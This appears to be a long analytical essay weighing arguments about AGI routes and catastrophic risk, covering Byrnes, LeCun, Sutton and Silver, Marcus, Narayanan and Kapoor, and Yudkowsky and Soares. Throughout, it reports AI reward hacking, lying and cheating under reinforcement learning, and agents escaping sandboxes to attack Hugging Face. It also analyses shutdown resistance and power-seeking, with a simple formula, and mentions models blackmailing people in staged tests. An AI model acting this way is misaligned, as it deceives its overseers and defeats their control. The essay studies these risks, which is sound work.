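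That factor is less of an obstacle if Byrnes is right about hardware. Multiplying 2 × 10²² operations by it gives about 8 × 10²⁶, roughly forty times what GPT-4 took. A large AI company could pay for that, but a small group with a few chips could not. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether the first working version is already about as efficient as the brain or a thousand times less efficient, which Greenblatt thinks is plausible.

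Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably contains many separate innovations, perhaps 20. Researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre AGI, and spend years looking for the rest. Someone else replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

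Byrnes accepts that early versions will be worse than later ones, but claims that they will not be impressive until nearly all the pieces are there. If progress stalled after that, he argues, researchers could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would suddenly make sense once researchers understood the main idea. He challenges his critics to name an obstacle that would let a system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. Greenblatt suggests the slow work of making the algorithm efficient. In July 2026 Byrnes added that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came largely from their dependence on data and computation, and would not recur with a brain-like system.

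They also disagree about hybrids. Greenblatt expects developers to get useful systems earlier by combining the new method with imitation, or with language models themselves. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would be less likely to notice that she hadn't understood him. That is a reason to doubt hybrids that always imitate, but engineers could instead use human data just to give a system a head start, as they did with the first version of AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games.

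### Why it would be ruthless

Byrnes expects this AI to lie, cheat and kill whenever that serves its goals, unless someone invents a way to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI could not found companies or invent new sciences by acting at random. It would need a way to find the rare actions that work, and he thinks only two are plausible in practice. Either the AI copies what skilled people do, or it searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, which he calls "consequentialism".

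A search for whatever achieves a goal does not by itself rule out harmful means. If the goal is a happy user, drugging the user by force may score well. If the programmers penalise lying, the system may learn to avoid getting caught. Reward functions are also easy to get wrong. One reinforcement learning program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Transformer describes agents at OpenAI that drove in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

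Those agents exploited careless scoring in simple games. They did not understand their programmers, let alone deceive them. For Byrnes's prediction to hold, the same tendency must appear in a system that can model people and plan around them. He thinks such a system is the natural result of making RL work well, whereas today's RL usually fails outside narrow settings.

Humans are an obvious counterexample, since by Byrnes's own account people run on reward and planning, and most are not ruthless. He answers that evolution gave them social instincts. Someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them want to queue or care whether Ahmed gets any. Most people do care a little about Ahmed, and about fitting in, because the brain's reward function makes those things feel good. Byrnes guesses that this part of the reward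 function amounts to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what that code is, and he is trying to find out.

This makes him somewhat less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field who also expects superintelligence to be lethal by default. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, through innate drives that then shape what each person comes to want, but AI programmers will get to write the drives themselves.

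Developers could try to avoid the problem by training a reward model on human judgments, as companies already do for chatbots. Byrnes thinks this works for chatbots because it only nudges behaviour they have already learned from people. If developers optimise a language model too hard against the reward model, it starts printing nonsense. In a brain-like AGI, the reward would have to shape all behaviour from scratch, and optimising hard would produce a capable agent with strange goals.

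Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, says in Transformer that an AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". Models trained on vast amounts of human writing pick up values that average out to roughly normal, and developers can adjust those values to make the models honest and helpful. He says we may have "dodged a bullet" by building products from such models instead of from blank-slate maximisers. His reasoning supports Byrnes's view that the brain-like approach is the more dangerous of the two, but it does not depend on Byrnes's timetable or his claim about a gaming card.

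### Why a language model might become ruthless too

Byrnes does not conclude that companies should stick to language models. He expects models that keep relying on imitation to fall short of superintelligence, and he expects someone to eventually build it another way. To get language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks developers would have to replace imitation with consequentialism, which would remove what makes today's models fairly safe.

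Byrnes describes how this could happen gradually. A pretrained model produces some friendly behaviour that would stay friendly, a little that would turn treacherous given the chance, and a good deal of behaviour that is merely rude or incoherent. He chose these proportions as an illustration and did not measure them. Training on human feedback removes much of the rude and incoherent behaviour. It cannot separate lasting friendliness from the treacherous kind, because the two look the same to human raters, but human writing contains far more of the lasting kind. RL with verifiable rewards then favours whatever succeeds, including cheating, and so dilutes the friendliness. In 2025 he cited, among other evidence, heavy users' reports that newer reasoning models were more prone to lie and cheat, though he noted that faulty training tasks had rewarded some of this. By summer 2026 he thought it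 a bad sign that a relatively small contribution from RL was already causing obvious problems.

Byrnes illustrates the effect of open-ended learning by imagining millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position went from the Stone Age to modern science with no outside teacher. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would pile up. He argues that they would have to select ideas by whether they bring about results, and that over the centuries this selection would remove the influence of human text.

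A commenter replied that humans have done all this without losing their social instincts. A model that had absorbed human goals by imitation might pursue results in a human way and keep doing so. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process by which Joe changes, at least not for subjects outside their training data. That argument is about whether the models could keep learning, and it doesn't show that human-like goals would disappear if they did. The thousands of years also matter to his conclusion, because a model might become dangerous after days or months of learning, when it would still have most of what it took from human text.

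### What Byrnes has revised

In early 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked Byrnes whether coding agents had gone further than he expected. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view, but that if he had been forced to guess beforehand, he would have been surprised by how much they can do. He had already dropped the word "plateau", with his comparison to chess engines, and instead said that language models will never match the brain in some abilities. He and Shapira also discussed this contrast in terms of airplanes and rockets. When pressed for a number, he put the chance of doom at 90%.

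He still thinks today's systems are weak at using new concepts that exist only in the context window, which is the weakness his linear algebra thought experiment was meant to expose. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing an odd programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he is. He also warned against generalising from programming, because companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and training environments and have worked especially hard on code.

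The revised view is easier to defend than a prediction of a plateau, but harder to test. Steady progress in mathematics and software no longer counts directly against it, and Byrnes admits that he finds it tricky to turn the supposed limit into concrete predictions. His confidence also varies. *Foom & Doom 1* says that language models will never reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", but in *Foom & Doom 2* he writes that he is "just not that confident" about this and supports planning for the possibility that they will. In the summer of 2026 he was still sure that they could not wipe out humanity and then colonise the galaxy. He was less confident when asked, in effect, whether they could wipe out humanity without surviving it themselves, but he leaned towards no.

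## The case that today's approach falls short, so the danger is distant

Byrnes doubts that language models will become superintelligent, yet he puts the chance of doom at 90%. Many people who share his doubt conclude instead that the danger is far off, because general intelligence needs ideas that nobody has had yet. Such doubt is common. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the best-known critics disagree about what is missing, and few of them rely only on the danger being far off when they discuss risk.

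### Yann LeCun and world models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left to found AMI Labs, a Paris company that launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. He considers language models useful, but in a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he called them a dead end as a route to superintelligence.

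Yann LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but that most of the real world is much less predictable than language, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. His favourite evidence is how quickly people and animals learn. He points out in his slides (LeCun, 2024) that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and a 10-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt. By contrast, Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer.

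The teenager also had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson. LeCun thinks those years supply what language models lack. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The quantity of visual data can't be the whole explanation, because people born blind receive far less of it and reason just as well.

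What LeCun wants is a world model. As he explained in a lecture at Brown University (2026), such a model takes the current state of the world and an action that the system imagines taking, and predicts the next state. A model that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste most of its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a summary. The blogger charlieoneill11 (2022), in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, describes the steps. One network encodes what the system has seen, *x*, and another encodes what it is trying to predict, *y*. A predictor then estimates the second code from the first. In simplified form, training reduces

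error = ‖ Pred(Enc(*x*)) − Enc(*y*) ‖²

The encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable. They could also give every input the same code, which would make the error zero but teach the system nothing, so training needs an extra mechanism to keep the codes informative.

JEPA would be one part of a larger agent. Slides by LeCun (2022) show a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a world model that predicts future states, and a cost module that computes "discomfort". An actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory records states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

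There is some evidence that this works. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version Meta built, moved particular objects on command that it had not seen before. So far, though, planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

The evidence that language models lack world models is mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment that trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later experiment, a transformer gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York City, but its internal map was full of impossible routes. Learning to predict sequences can therefore produce either a real model of the world or a patchwork, and good answers alone don't show which of the two a system has.

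### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun wants AI to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A language model's good behaviour comes from training on examples, and an unusual request can get around it. The system he proposes would choose every action by searching for one with a low penalty, so developers could build in penalties that no user could remove. A kitchen robot, for example, might incur a huge penalty for swinging a knife near a person. Digital Watch reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel and thinks major harm is extremely unlikely if engineers do their job properly.

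The hard part is writing the cost functions. LeCun's agent has a learned world model, a planner and a built-in source of discomfort, so it resembles the model-based RL systems that worry Byrnes most. A safeguard against harming people has to recognise harm in the system's own learned representations, and a planner that searches widely will tend to find plans that the safeguard wrongly scores as harmless. Nobody has written a cost function that stays reliable when the planner is much more capable than its designers.

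In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun remains unworried, and in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called such incidents totally preventable. He blamed this one on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents did exactly what their developers had asked. If so, the incident is awkward for his own proposal, because systems that faithfully pursued an objective did something their developers did not want. It also shows that a leading company can fail to do the proper engineering on which his confidence depends.

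Distance plays little part in his argument. In the 2023 debate he accepted dates for human-level AI similar to those of his opponents.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver think language models learn from the wrong source. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods with plenty of computation usually beat building human thinking into a machine. Silver was his doctoral student and led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 to 2026, including the work on AlphaZero. At Ineffable Intelligence, he hopes to reach superintelligence with systems that learn entirely from their own actions, without imitating human data.

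One of the basic methods is temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The system keeps an estimate *V* of how much future reward to expect from each situation, and corrects it after every step:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [ *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) ]

Here *s* is the old situation, *s*′ is the new one, and *r* is any reward received on the way. The number γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a game-playing program gives a position a 0.5 chance of winning, then moves to a position it rates at 0.9. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no immediate reward, it raises the first estimate to 0.54. The program learns this before the game ends and without a teacher. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system uses much the same algorithm.

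Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives language models some of this, but they still struggle in conditions that animals routinely handle, where no answer is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action earned the reward.

Silver's method is less certain to work outside games, since AlphaZero had fixed rules, unlimited practice and a clear winner in every game. Silver is betting that the learning strategy will carry over to new fields even though tricks learned in chess won't. Ineffable has no product and probably won't have one for a long time.

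Neither man's criticism of language models is a reason to worry less about AI risk. Transformer says alignment is probably harder for systems that learn only from experience, and that an agent exploiting its scoring rule becomes a serious problem when it is managing a hospital or a power grid instead of playing a game. Sutton has argued in public talks that AI will eventually succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

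### Combining networks with symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks language models lack reliable reasoning with explicit concepts and rules. Early AI relied on such rules. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements. People could follow such a program's reasoning, but it contained only the knowledge that the doctors could put into words, and it broke easily. Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, in which neural networks handle patterns and a symbolic part handles explicit reasoning.

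Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, is building a system meant to add and connect concepts after training, using a symbolic procedure. Cao believes people think with a graph of concepts that they keep revising. The company says its platform proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing when asked for a strong, light and flexible sheet. This is weak evidence for a new method, because journalists at Transformer got a similar answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades.

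A language model that writes proofs for a proof checker, or programs for an interpreter, is already a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods in a loose sense. So even if Marcus is right that neural networks need symbols, today's companies could still build advanced AI by adding symbolic parts to their current systems.

In *Six or Seven Predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and wrote that scaling had reached diminishing returns and that agents had not proved reliable. But he also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and has argued that unreliable AI in wide use can do serious harm long before anyone builds AGI.

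### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a reason that doesn't depend on any technical limit. Someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the transformation of the economy to take decades, as it did with electricity.

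Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that their argument applies to every kind of AI, and that they would expect slow effects even if abilities advanced quickly. They were puzzled when readers disappointed by GPT-5 began to agree with them. Among other evidence, they cite the fact that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

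In their separate case about safety, they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent or impossible, and they think people can keep control of AI without solving alignment. They don't expect AI that improves itself to become superintelligent, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

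The argument's weak point is its premise that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That seems right for job losses or bad medical advice. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in a sandbox, and the attack didn't require any hospital or bank to adopt them. Slow uptake also does little to stop a small group from misusing a model that is already widely available.

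Their one checkable prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events. It still holds, but barely. Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points per question.

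Since then, the two have moved somewhat closer to their opponents' views. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, and they make measuring progress towards self-improving AI one of their main research projects. They still expect human institutions to set the pace of change.

### Scoring a sceptic's predictions

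In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis gave sceptics of language models an unusually testable forecast that the models would become useful tools but never AGI. He described their abilities as limited to problems whose solutions are in the training data and problems very similar to those.

| Prediction | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will beat FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025, or perhaps not for years | About nine months late |
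| GPT-5, and later GPT-6, will bring only subtle improvements | Partly right about GPT-5, wrong since |
| RL will not help much beyond tasks that are easy to check | Largely holding |
| Agents will keep breaking down on complex software | Mostly wrong |
| Rival views will lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Someone will find a different approach, probably in the 2030s | Too early to say |

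Benjamin Todd reports in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. GPT-5 did disappoint many people. Ruthenis expected GPT-6 to be trained with about ten thousand times more computation, possibly by 2029. OpenAI has since used that name for models released in 2026, so part of his prediction can no longer be tested as he meant it.

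His worst predictions were about software. Agents can translate a program of half a million lines, so it isn't true that they fail whenever code becomes complex. Even people who expected fast progress were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March her software forecast already looked clearly too low (Cotra 2026, *hurtling through 2026*).

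The prediction about easy checking has proved the most accurate. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Progress in forecasting is a partial exception. A forecaster must weigh messy evidence, but events eventually provide a clear answer.

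Ruthenis also did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. It is unclear exactly when mathematics would count as solved, but after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, his remaining predictions deserve less confidence than he gave them.

A commenter complained that the observations Ruthenis said would change his mind would be of something that was practically AGI already, so they were useless as early warnings. Another replied that this might be unavoidable, because people have repeatedly picked a task that seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess, and then seen a narrow program do it. If the second commenter is right, sceptics like Ruthenis might not find out they were wrong until very late.

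### From "a new approach is needed" to "the danger is distant"

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes complained that people treat the claim that language models will never be enough as a refutation of AI risk. Venkatesh Rao, for example, argued that a language model could not be a powerful agent but that an AI with a robot body might be. Byrnes replied that people would then build AIs with robot bodies, and that Rao should have asked whether those would be dangerous. In "Why I am not an AI doomer", Sarah Constantin agreed that AGI would kill everyone by default and doubted only that it would come soon from scaling language models.

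Byrnes pointed out that the case for AI risk is much older than language models. The original arguments could still be wrong, but they never relied on language models, so showing that these models fall short does not weaken the arguments.

Byrnes thought sceptics could be confident that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023, and probably not in 2024, but could not be confident that it was more than 10 or 20 years away. The field had changed enormously in the previous 10 or 20 years, and methods that did not yet exist could appear and mature in the next 10 or 20. Ruthenis guessed that the missing ideas would take 5 to 15 years to find, and added that by default everyone would die within a year of someone finding them.

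### How long a new approach might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses a simple rule to estimate the wait for the next major advance. Suppose a method has led the field for *T* years and will lead it for *L* years in total before an equally important advance arrives. The rule assumes that today is a random moment in that period, so the fraction already past, *T*/*L*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than *t* years if *L* is greater than *T* + *t*, which means *T*/*L* is less than *T*/(*T* + *t*), so the chance of that is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The estimate depends on which earlier advance the next one has to match, because that determines *T*.

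| Advance to match | *T* in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Human feedback and chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years | 71% |

A sceptic and an optimist can use this formula to reach opposite conclusions by choosing different rows. The list of landmarks also reflects hindsight. It omits the popularisation of backpropagation in 1986, the method that still trains neural networks, and including it would split the long gap between 1967 and 2010 into two shorter ones. Someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected an equal advance by 1985. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010,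 and the rule would have given a wait that long about a 21% chance (9/43). The long wait is compatible with the rule, but only because the rule excludes so little.

The next big advance might also not be the one that produces AGI. If an advance as large as deep learning has a 38% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 50% chance of supplying everything that is missing, the chance of both is about 19%, and the time needed to develop it would lower the chance of AGI within the decade further. Someone sure that language models will fail can therefore reasonably expect more time than someone who thinks they will succeed. But a chance of nearly one in five within a decade is still too high to call the danger distant.

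A sceptic who calls the danger distant would have to argue that several large advances are missing and that researchers must find them one after another. LeCun's 2024 slides list world models, common sense, memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning as missing. But he presents them as parts of a single architecture, which his company is already trying to build.

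## The case that the danger does not depend on the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect much the same catastrophe whether the first superintelligence is a language model, a brain-like system or something built on LeCun's architecture. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the two wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a companion page to the book, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, they write that the answer is unclear and that their warning concerns superintelligence, not LLMs in particular. They discuss LLMs because that approach is working now and because studying it shows how little anyone understands the systems companies are building.

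In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also call today's approach a dead end for alignment, even if it is "perfectly good from a capabilities perspective". *Why does gradient descent matter?* gives their reason. Engineers understand the code for gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights in training, but not the billions of weights it produces. When they train for a new ability, they get whatever mostly working solution the procedure happens to find. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers can't reliably choose the system's goals either.

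This complaint applies not only to language models but also to LeCun's world models and Silver's reward-driven agents, because they are trained networks too. The complaint would not apply to a system whose designers understood how it worked inside. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason in principle why people could not build an aligned superintelligence that way, though they don't want a return to the hand-written rules of early AI. Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" also argues for understanding before building. So the route does matter to them in that they can imagine a safe one, though they think nobody is close to it.

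### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the central argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in 2007 and published in 2008. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. A switched-off robot wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire some. If someone gave it a different goal, it would stop trying to win at chess, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. Nobody needs to program in a fear of death or a love of power. Omohundro said he didn't care whether the designers used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures would act on all of them.

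He also argued that different designs would grow more alike. By a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit must act as if it chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(outcome | *a*) × *U*(outcome)

Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to find and remove such flaws in itself.

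The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that last step. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he pointed out that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it does not expect anyone to take advantage, and that fixing every inconsistency costs effort. But the chess robot's reasons for staying switched on don't depend on its being perfectly consistent, and Bostrom kept that part of the argument. He divided it into two theses:

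- **Orthogonality:** more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.
- **Instrumental convergence:** some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The intermediate goals he lists are self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal might lead to all of them. An agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

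Bostrom acknowledged the limits of this argument. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. He thought an agent without easy ways to gather resources might not try to, and that rival agents would complicate its choices in ways nobody fully understood.

The argument also assumes that the AI has goals. Omohundro made this part of his definition of an intelligent system, so his argument doesn't cover a system without goals, however capable. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, tries to justify the assumption. It argues that long projects in the real world keep running into surprises, so an AI that completes them must adapt its plans and persist. The chess program Stockfish changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes, but it always plays to win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people who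 get in its way as one more obstacle.

That is a good reason to expect persistence from any AI that can run a long project, however people build it. But a persistent AI can still have limits on the methods it will use. A builder can finish a house despite bad weather and late deliveries without stealing bricks. MIRI's conclusion also depends on the assumption that an AI's limits will fail as its abilities grow.

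### From an incentive to a prediction

Several philosophers think the argument is too weak to support a forecast of catastrophe. J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that randomly picked desires would bias an AI towards certain choices but would not guarantee any of them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad examined the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concluded that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the claim that agents have a reason to avoid human override whatever their goals, but concedes that one cannot make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

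A simple model shows what else a prediction needs. Suppose people want to shut an agent down. Its goal has a chance *p* of success if it keeps running and *q* if it accepts the shutdown. If it resists, it escapes with probability *s*, and if it fails to escape, the goal's chance drops to *f*. An agent that cares only about the goal will resist when

*s* > (*q* − *f*) / (*p* − *f*)

| Agent | *p* | *q* | *f* | Resists if its chance of escape exceeds |
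|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a long project half finished | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Has almost certainly finished its task, which people would undo if it resisted and failed | 1 | 0.999 | 0 | 99.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that whether an agent resists depends on both what it wants and how powerful it is. The agent in the first row gives in when its chance of escape is 10% and resists when the chance is 80%, though its goal is the same. The agent in the second row has almost nothing to gain, and would resist only if it were nearly sure to win. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached a compatible conclusion from a more general framework. He found some truth in the thesis but thought it might predict little, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts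 more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about.

### Bostrom's separate paths

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed five possible paths to something far more intelligent than people: artificial intelligence, the emulation of whole brains, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, says that having several paths makes it more likely that people will get there by at least one of them. If each path had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real paths are not independent, since several rely on the same advances in computing and neuroscience, so having five raises the chance by less than this calculation suggests.

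Bostrom divided the paths differently in an article that year, The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, and compared their merits.

| Path | Method | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | Borrow the brain's basic principles | Undesirable, because it could work without full understanding |
| Mathematics | Work out intelligence from first principles | Better, because programmers would have to understand what they built |
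| Brute force | Use huge computation, for example to run genetic algorithms | Undesirable, because computation can stand in for understanding |
| Whole brain emulation | Scan a brain and simulate it | Early versions would probably be distorted, human-ish minds |
| Enhanced people | Improve human intelligence and institutions first | Perhaps the most attractive, though it would bring AI sooner |

Language models are not in the table. They seem closest to a mixture of brain-inspired AI and brute force, the two paths he liked least.

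Bostrom thought some routes were more dangerous than others. In 2012 he wrote that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If copying a brain can pass on human motives, training on human writing might too, as Marblestone believes.

### Agents that do the task and stop

The strongest objection rests on that possibility. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), a commentary co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, argues that the classic case treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Developers don't draw goals at random, and LLMs, which learn largely by imitation, mostly behave as if they had roughly human goals. The models have also become excellent at reasoning without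 showing any tendency to turn the world into paperclips.

Salib questioned whether an AI would want to improve itself, because it could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. People face the same problem when they build AI.

Liron Shapira found the objection more persuasive in early 2026, after using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He told Byrnes that agents that work for a while and then stop for the next command were easier to build than he had thought. He was becoming less convinced that even an AI asked to make a cup of coffee would be inclined to "hardcore optimize the universe". He called the change in his view slight but significant, and still expected a later generation of AI to take control from humanity.

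Byrnes answered that future AI would have a very different disposition because it would belong to a different paradigm. He can argue this, but it does not support the view that the route is unimportant. If LLMs are safe because they imitate people, and brain-like AI is dangerous because it doesn't, then the danger depends a great deal on the route.

The commentary in AI Frontiers raises the same worry as Byrnes, that RL with verifiable rewards may pull models back towards inhuman goals. It also argues that even AIs with human-like goals might fight people over scarce resources, since people fight one another over them. This is a different argument for a danger that survives a change of method. Salib and his co-author want to reduce that danger by giving capable AIs some legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property.

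### Whether good behaviour now is evidence about later

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that an AI that deeply wants to help would look the same in ordinary use as one with strange motives that usually coincide with helpfulness. They compare the second kind to humans, whose desires served evolution's "purpose" of passing on genes until people invented birth control.

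In terms of probability, an observation *E* changes the odds between the two explanations like this:

new odds = old odds × *P*(*E* | deeply helpful) / *P*(*E* | strange motives)

If companies train hard for polite behaviour, both kinds of AI will nearly always be polite. If, for illustration, one kind is polite 99% of the time and the other 95%, a polite answer multiplies the odds that an AI is the first kind by only 1.04. This multiplier is larger for someone who, like Shapira, once expected useful agents to go wrong even on small errands, so he was right to change his mind somewhat.

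Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on misbehaviour in unusual situations, such as models blackmailing people in staged tests, than on politeness. This is reasonable, since developers were training the models not to misbehave. But they also write that nobody knows how far lessons from LLMs will carry over to superintelligence. That caution applies to evidence from bad behaviour as well as good.

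*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay that was debated at length online, tries to answer the point about ability. It argued that current models wrote out their reasoning and were not clever enough to hide a plot in it, yet nobody had seen them scheming to take over the world, so there was little reason to expect them to start. This is better evidence than polite behaviour, since a model that held back only for lack of opportunity might well mention that in its reasoning. But it is limited, because an agent with no chance of taking over has little reason to think about it. Commenters disagreed even about a simpler case, in which ChatGPT had invented quotations from a document it couldn't read. One thought the model had shaped the quotations to look good to him, while another considered them ordinary errors.

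The reply's more specific claim is that restraint will break down as ability grows. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same kind of thinking gets around both technical problems and programmers' safeguards. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that customers want AI that perseveres, so companies have already retrained models that seemed lazy.

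*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* considers a large international effort to train an AI for restraint by penalising it for doing more than a task requires. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce only a "surface patch", which would fail in an AI capable of something like curing cancer. They point out that a lazy person might create a tireless servant if it were easy, and a lazy AI might likewise build a harder-working one. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable plan than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They say this has been a recurring lesson of research so far, but none of that research involved an AI that could cure cancer.

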